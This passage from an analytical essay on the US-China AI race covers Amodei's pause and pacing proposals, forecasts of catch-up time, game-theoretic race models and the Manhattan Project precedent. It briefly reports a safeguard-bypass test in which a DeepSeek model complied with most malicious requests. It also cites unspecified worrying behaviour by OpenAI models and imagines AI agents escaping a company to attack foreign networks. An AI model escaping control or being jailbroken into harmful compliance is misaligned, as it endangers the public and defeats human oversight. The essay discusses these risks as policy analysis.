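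Shultz disputes the assumption that Chinese developers would be more reckless. He thinks Amodei offers no evidence that they are unconcerned about losing control of AI. He also says it is untrue that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Anthropic did give some evidence in May. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But this evidence is mostly about misuse, so it is little help in judging whether Chinese companies would be worse at keeping control of a very capable model, and the worst known failure of control happened at OpenAI.

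### The December statement on a pause

In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, on 6 December, he said that the industry should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and even less likely to last long, but said "we should try".

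The two statements conflict less than they seem to. He opposed a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a verifiable pause that bound China would remove that concern. A pause would still delay the benefits of AI, which was his other reason for opposing one, but he seems to think an extra year or two for safety research would be worth the delay.

He still opposes a pause by the United States alone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he considers a global slowdown more realistic. In his view, democracies would slow China with export controls and better security, and China would also limit its own AI because the technology threatens the CCP's hold on power. This is more hopeful about Beijing than the September rule, which assumed that Chinese projects would continue at full speed. If the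 Chinese government did hold its companies back, American companies could slow down for longer without falling behind. But they would have to know about the restraint, and Beijing might see no need to prove it to Washington if it was acting for its own reasons.

### What a waiting period would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, has estimated how much the November measures would delay progress. It generously assumed that a 60- to 90-day waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, however small. The estimated delay depends on the milestone.

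| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The second milestone probably moves further because waiting slows research more as AI does more of it. Researchers keep working during the wait, but with an older model.

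Lifland also found that a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model underestimates the delay somewhat. Research would continue during those six weeks, and a company could presumably use what it learned to improve the later run.

If China did not wait too, a two-month delay would use up between a quarter and half of the measured lead, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up anywhere from two-fifths of it to more than all of it. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies also slowed down without American work to learn from. Even so, the longer delay is about the most the rule allows, and it is well short of the year that Amodei wants.

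Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough. His group believes getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as its own Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This last resort is almost the same as Amodei's rule.

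The two sides differ mainly on how hard it is to make a superintelligent AI safe. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small, and he calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The complaint seems fair, because although current models may well teach researchers a great deal, nobody can tell from them whether the safety work will take two years or ten.

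An immediate pause would start to shrink the United States' lead on the first day. The country would have months to agree on limits with China, while the technology for checking them is still being developed. Lifland accepts that the United States might have to resume development, but by then it would have used up much of the time it needed to proceed slowly.

His group also disagrees with Amodei about how to pace development. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe enough, and he thinks such judgements will inevitably be disputed because no one can assess these risks well today. He would still let the government block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting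 companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### Gift, capture or containment

American critics say the plan would help China. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that President Trump dismissed calls for his administration to step in, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Amodei's answer is the rule that limits any slowdown to the length of the lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei added in November that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both answers depend on the lead being real. If Chinese laboratories have unreleased models that are much better than their public ones, American companies could slow down too much before they noticed.

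Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping the rules in their own favour. O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, had answered the same charge that month in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because taking the warning at face value would be disturbing.

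The details of Amodei's plan are better evidence than sincerity, since a sincere person can still propose rules that suit a large company. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they have obeyed every regulation. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for the opposite. But Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead in November.

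Beijing objected to the other half of the plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

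This description of the plan is mostly accurate. Amodei wants to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and he would reply that without such measures it would be too risky for democracies to slow down at all. The plan can work only if China's own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI outweigh its resentment of these restrictions. There are some signs of this. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

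Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek to make chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to write such code as well as he does within a year. He continues because he thinks other companies would build the models anyway, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. American accelerationists make a similar argument about China.

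### What governments have agreed

The main result in the United States so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to Amodei's November essay, it recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company can turn evaluators away without breaking the law, so Karpf's objection applies to the accord too.

The clearest written commitment with China dates from Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Amodei cites a White House fact sheet on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) also reports an official dialogue on AI between the two governments. A fact sheet is one government's account and has much less force than a treaty. The hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it could be useful if, say, AI agents escaped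 from an American company and began attacking Chinese networks, because Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack. IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and what is known of the results comes mostly from each side's later statements. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the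 talks included this agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement covers how armies use AI and does not limit the speed of development.

China has not said whether it would join a pause. On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China agreed with coordinated measures like those Amodei had described. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China had noted the remarks, that governments should improve their safeguards against loss of control in good time, and that China supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations and similar bodies. This was milder than the ministry's response in September, when it condemned "fearmongering" after a question about Amodei's essay. A framework built on broad consensus at the United Nations would probably take years to negotiate, while the American lead is a matter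 of months.

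## What a six-month lead would be worth

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when AI models begin to do most of the engineering in AI research. Six months is the middle of the measured range for released models. American leaders could use such a lead to gain power over China, or to slow down and make their models safer. The value of either choice depends on whether the lead would grow or shrink.

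### How a lead grows and shrinks

A lead can grow through recursive self-improvement, because the leader's models can do more of the work of building their successors than the follower's weaker models can. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a scenario that begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Research at the end runs ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

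A constant lag in time then becomes a growing gap in capability. By Gan's formulas, a rival on the same path but exactly six months behind would have covered only about 30% of the distance when the leader finished, and the gap would be about 12 times as wide as at the start.

The 18 months are a guess, however. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts for this stretch, with medians from nine to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If this stretch took ten years, a six-month lead would matter much less.

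A lead shrinks through spillover, the progress a follower makes by reading, copying or stealing the leader's work, or by hiring the leader's staff. Gan calls this diffusion. It is strongest when the follower is far behind, because there is more to copy.

### The follower equation

Gan's equation for the follower has two parts. Each month the follower gains whatever its own research adds, plus a fixed share of the remaining gap. Write L for the leader's capability, F for the follower's, r for the follower's own research and δ for the share of the gap that spillover closes each month:

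dF/dt = r + δ(L − F)

The left side is how fast the follower improves. Its own research, r, grows as it gets more compute and better models. Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month. Spillover stops once the follower passes the leader.

A simpler version with a constant r shows what happens if the leader halts. If one unit is the progress the leader used to make in a month, a six-month lead is six units. At first the follower also advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from spillover. When it has closed half the gap, spillover adds only 0.4 a month, and near the end it has almost nothing left to copy. The first three units take just under four months and the last three more than eight. Catching up takes 12 months in total, twice the original lead. The general formula for the catch-up time is (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/r), where G is the gap when the leader stops.

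In Gan's full version, the follower also needs 12 months, and spillover supplies 81% of its initial progress. But Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lag as inputs, both from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and calculated the amount of spillover that would fit them. In the simpler version, the same 12 months would imply 94% spillover for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead, and nobody has measured the real share.

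How quickly the follower catches up depends heavily on its compute. If it had as much as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, even with no spillover. This is less than the six-month lag because the leader made the same progress earlier, with less compute.

China is probably somewhere between these cases. The follower in Gan's main example does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, whereas Alexander estimates that China has about a tenth of America's compute. Gan's results for intermediate cases suggest that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need eight or nine months, if it used its chips as well as the leader did.

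In Gan's main example, a leader six months ahead could safely stop for 12 months because the follower would run out of things to copy. Against a rival with equal compute, the leader could not safely stop for even five months. This difference affects Amodei's rule that the lead should limit any slowdown.

The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of spillover, for instance through better security, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises it to 13.5. Both gains are useful but fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

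### Why some slowdowns add to the danger

Gan also estimates the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI. At full speed the leader alone has a 75% chance of causing one, another judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the distance, which takes only three months. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

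The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races at full speed.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Risk if both continue to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
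| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

With no follower, the ceiling would reduce the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would reduce it to 68%. If a follower is racing and the first to finish ends the danger, both measures make the world less safe. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable and most dangerous. The unrestrained follower then catches up at a high capability and adds its own risk, which rises from 13 percentage points in the full-speed race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule about older models.

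An early pause works better because the leader stops while its models are weaker, gains safety knowledge that protects every later model, and then restarts with the chips it has accumulated. This poses a problem for Amodei. His proposed waiting period resembles the rule about older models, and he hopes to have time to spare when the models become dangerous.

But the advantage of pausing early also depends on Gan's assumption that researchers learn as much from a month of safety research at the start of the scenario as at the end. If they learn less from weaker models, as Amodei believes, an early pause would achieve less. The pace of development matters too. When Gan stretches the scenario from 18 to 36 months, the best pause begins in the fifteenth month and still leaves a 49% risk.

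These percentages describe an invented scenario, so the differences between policies are more informative than the levels. The year's pause cuts the risk to 29% only if the leader, once it finishes, can make the follower's project harmless; otherwise the risk remains 94%. So even a leader that wants its lead only for safety may need power over its rival.

### Could the lead become a decisive advantage?

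A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one side to impose its will on all others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

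Those who value a six-month lead argue that superintelligent AI would compress years of military research into months. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing could get through. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that for the lead to be decisive, the gain in military power must be very sudden, because other countries could keep up with a gradual one. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities does not have to obey Washington.

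On Gan's figures, six months might be enough for a sudden gain in ability, but it is very little time to build weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also stress that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. A missile shield, for example, needs large numbers of sensors and interceptors, and even with a perfect design, the factories to make them would still have to be built.

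Cyberattacks largely avoid this problem because nobody has to manufacture them. But the United States led China in hacking by about six months in July 2026, and that lead did not let it dictate terms. A six-month gap may matter far more between superintelligent hackers, but an American president would still have to risk whole cities on a cyberattack disabling every Chinese missile, without being able to test it first.

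If AI did improve fast enough to get around these obstacles, its makers might lose control of it, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should worry more about it. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. It would also have to improve extremely quickly to get so far ahead, which would leave researchers very little time to adapt their safety methods.

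This argument is strong because it uses the accelerationists' own assumption. Someone who expects gradual progress can worry less about losing control, but has much less reason to expect a six-month lead to bring dominance.

### How a rival might respond

China could act against an American AI project before it was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to threaten its survival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its AI lead permanent.

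Such a threat can deter only if the rival can recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it, and both are doubtful. From outside the data centre, a training run that produces a superintelligence may look much like any other large run. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would do enough damage, and bombing American data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. The damage would also have to last, since on Gan's assumptions China would have to stop American work for a year to draw level.

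Stealing the model weights would let China catch up at once, with much less danger of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if American companies cannot prevent espionage, China can keep pace, but if they can prevent it, China has more reason to attack. Safety hawks, who want better security, need an answer to this dilemma. The best one is probably an agreement that gives China some assurance about what the United States will do with its lead.

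Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma. One country takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off. AI is especially prone to this because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead and by how much.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence avoids a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might conceal how close it was, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind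 regularly resorted to military force, though this is only weak evidence because players do not have to live with the consequences.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a government would start a preventive war. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a research programme that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese leader who saw clear signs that American AI was rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily if both sides believed they were racing to build superintelligence.

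### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also suggested that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the dangerous stage to work on alignment, and that it could later set up international safety rules from a position of strength. Slowing down seems a more realistic use of six months than seeking military dominance, because it would require neither new weapons nor a way around China's nuclear deterrent.

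In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research with the usual 5% of compute reduces the hazard from every later model by almost two-thirds. During a pause, the leader can move its capability research budget into safety. That gives safety researchers 11 times as much compute, but under Gan's formula they learn only about twice as fast. A longer pause might therefore be worth more than a larger budget.

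Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would want to spend the lead this way, and they see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration. It was also unclear how the United States would get China to accept its safety rules. From outside, China would struggle to tell whether American laboratories were using the time for safety or for weapons.

The authors favour joint safety research, partly because it could succeed even if arms control failed. The research would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to align the resulting system. Gan's figures support this. If both countries race to the finish, the risk is 94% even if the United States pauses for a year, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. So the United States might gain a good deal by giving away its safety results, as long as they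 did not also help China build more capable models.

### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses game theory to study how much safety a leader can keep without losing the race. In its model, several teams are building a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

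Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could win by cutting its own precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The rival could still win by going below 0.3, but that would be worth less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth exactly 0.3 (half of 0.6). The risk of disaster falls to 40%.

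In this model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead leaves more room for safety, but halving the enmity would raise safety as much as doubling the lead.

Knowing their own and each other's capabilities can make competing teams less safe, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to take fewer precautions. In a model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

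These results depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number for decisiveness, which determines how reliably the better performance wins. Under its formula, a lead of 0.3 gives a 65% chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, but more than 99% when it is 20.

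More decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model, because sacrificing a little safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Countries that learn their rival's capability compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, and the risk is lower when each side knows the other's capability than when each knows only its own. Better public measurements of the gap between the United States and China would therefore probably reduce the danger, unless a lead of a few months would be highly decisive.

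A longer lead does not always make the follower safer, because a desperate follower may take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier model by Stafford's group found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

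*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also supports this. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half, at a growing risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those ahead, and players copied opponents who had just chosen it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers' preregistered predictions failed and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. If governments behave similarly, a longer American lead could make the United States more careful and China more reckless.

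Katzke and Futerman ask whether a country should race at all. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead unless it could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, for example through inspections.

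They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, chosen to fit their argument, are 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

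The conclusion depends mostly on the value of racing alone, set here at 2. If it were 9, a country would need better than even odds that the other was holding back before it held back too. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes that case, with a successful secret advance worth 3.2 to a country and mutual restraint worth 2.5. An agreement in Gan's model therefore needs constant monitoring and may last only a limited time.

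Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by citing the risks of war, losing control of the AI, and damaging democracy at home. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any army would also have power over their own country. Someone who thought these risks were small would choose a much higher value.

Both sides may keep racing even if they would rather stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that face a high risk of disaster and want to stop only if their rivals do. In the model, when firms cannot monitor one another well, each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first.

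Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. An accelerationist who expects a useful economic and military edge, but not dominance, can accept the whole argument and still want the United States to stay ahead. For that person, a six-month lead would be worth about as much as a similar lead in any other important technology.

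## The atomic bomb: a race with Germany and a four-year monopoly

The China commission modelled its proposal for a national AGI programme on the Manhattan Project. The United States began that project as a race against Germany, but Germany had decided against a crash programme by the time the Americans started building on a large scale. The American monopoly on atomic bombs after the war lasted four years, about half as long as US intelligence analysts had expected.

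### The race against Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. By the end of April 1939 Germany's war office had a secret nuclear project. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned the government that no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten to use one in return.

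The American programme started slowly. It spent $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Fear of Germany helped drive the increase. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). He assumed that the Germans were just as capable and might have started earlier, and the warning also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

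Compton was right about German ability. The historian Mark Walker considers the two projects comparable until the summer of 1942. But the previous winter, German Army Ordnance had concluded that atomic bombs could not come in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research to a civilian council. The scientists then persuaded the armaments minister, Albert Speer, to support them generously, as Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). They warned him that the Americans, with far greater resources, were apparently working on a bomb, but they did not promise him one. So scientists in both countries used the other side's progress, real or imagined, to win support for their own work.

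The lead grew quickly after that. German physicists had wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material and depended on heavy water from Norway, a supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In February 1945 a German reactor came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction, more than two years after an American reactor had achieved one in December 1942. Germany had also built none of the huge plants needed to make material for bombs.

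### What the Allies knew

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced, and wrote in January 1944 that he could not dismiss the danger while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June, he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Allies were not sure of this until the spring of 1945.

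Paul Rosbaud, a British spy, is also said to have reported as early as 1942 that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* acknowledges that the evidence is thin.

About 20 months before they bombed Hiroshima, the Allies had reasonable evidence that Germany had no bomb programme. Groves's caution is understandable, since failing to find a programme does not prove there isn't one, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But Wellerstein notes that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. The Americans' delay in looking is harder to excuse. Groves did not set up an intelligence group to study enemy work until late 1943, more than a year after the decision to start building.

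### Why the work went on

By then officials were considering other uses for the bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the work would change if Japan were the intended target. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

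Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file that made him out to be a Soviet spy, then conceded that it was worthless but insisted that he not tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

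Many of the others had also joined because of Germany. They most often told Rotblat that they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat was writing 40 years later and had an interest in contrasting himself with those who stayed, but politicians had similar reasons to continue. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

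Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks racing was still a reasonable way to make sure Hitler did not have the only bomb. That seems right for 1942, when the two projects were level, but much less so for late 1944. It is unclear what would have happened without the Manhattan Project, but *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that the bomb would have come several years later, and probably to several countries at once.

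The scientists feared a German bomb, but they still checked for one catastrophic risk. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would burn the whole planet. Compton, though alarmed about a German bomb, later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. New calculations convinced the group that such a reaction was impossible. Ord credits them for taking the danger seriously, but notes that secrecy ruled out any outside review and that the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. They could also use physics to settle their question before the first test, whereas nobody can yet do such a calculation for a superintelligent AI.

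### A forecast that was four years out

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most of the American forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collects them and a British one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) includes the estimate by Bush and his colleague James Conant.

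| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
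| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

War on the Rocks reports that Groves expected the Soviets to take 20 years to build an atomic bomb and that President Truman thought they would never build one. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

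The analysts had tried to estimate Soviet progress from the uranium and equipment available to the Soviet Union. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade uranium ore, prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing the ore. The analysts then assumed that the Soviets would develop a bomb no faster than the United States had.

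The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. In early 1947 a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the amount was enough for the Soviets to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that this would supply two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the conclusion because it did not fit their figures for Soviet ore. The Soviets were already mining lower-grade deposits in the Urals.

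This history shows why it is risky to infer China's position in AI from its supply of chips. Controls on an input can slow a rival, but they also encourage the country that imposes them to assume they are working. The measured lead in AI has a better basis because released models can be tested, but estimates of unreleased Chinese models depend more on indirect evidence.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

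The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb could be built. Until then, any government had to consider that it might spend a fortune on a bomb programme and get nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterward. OpenAI's release of o1 had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

The US government also published a good deal about the project in the Smyth Report, which came out on 12 August 1945 and described how the project had separated uranium and made plutonium. Groves had commissioned the report to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It left out implosion, the method of detonating plutonium by squeezing it with explosives. The report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of what was in it. But the second edition left out a sentence about reactor poisoning,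 a problem that can stall a reactor, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions realised that the problem must be important.

Most of what the Soviets already knew came from spies. In March 1943 agents reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which is much easier to obtain than bomb-grade uranium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered 10,000 typed pages.

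Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because of the early news about plutonium. Without the spies, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Even the later date is about two years before the CIA's most probable date, so espionage explains at most half of the error.

The Soviets also gained from the defeat of Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led their programme, said that captured German uranium let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. German specialists under Nikolaus Riehl made uranium metal near Moscow. Steury perhaps overstates German expertise. He writes that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb, but Heisenberg's group never had a working reactor. The year saved by the uranium may also overlap with the time saved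 by spying, because a bomb needed both material and a design.

A comparison with Britain suggests that the Soviets' own effort mattered a great deal. British scientists had worked openly inside the Manhattan Project, yet Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Stalin gave the work top priority in 1945, and his engineers had to use ore that was sometimes only 1% or 2% uranium.

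Ord concludes from the spying that the key ideas behind a new technology will leak within two months to two years, even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. He therefore warns AI developers against building powerful AI first and leaving safety until the end, when rivals would be close behind. But the Soviets had the details of the implosion design by October 1945 and still needed almost four years to build a bomb. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while most of the money went on factories, which spies could not copy. AI developers have less of this protection, because stolen model weights are a finished product.

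### What the monopoly bought

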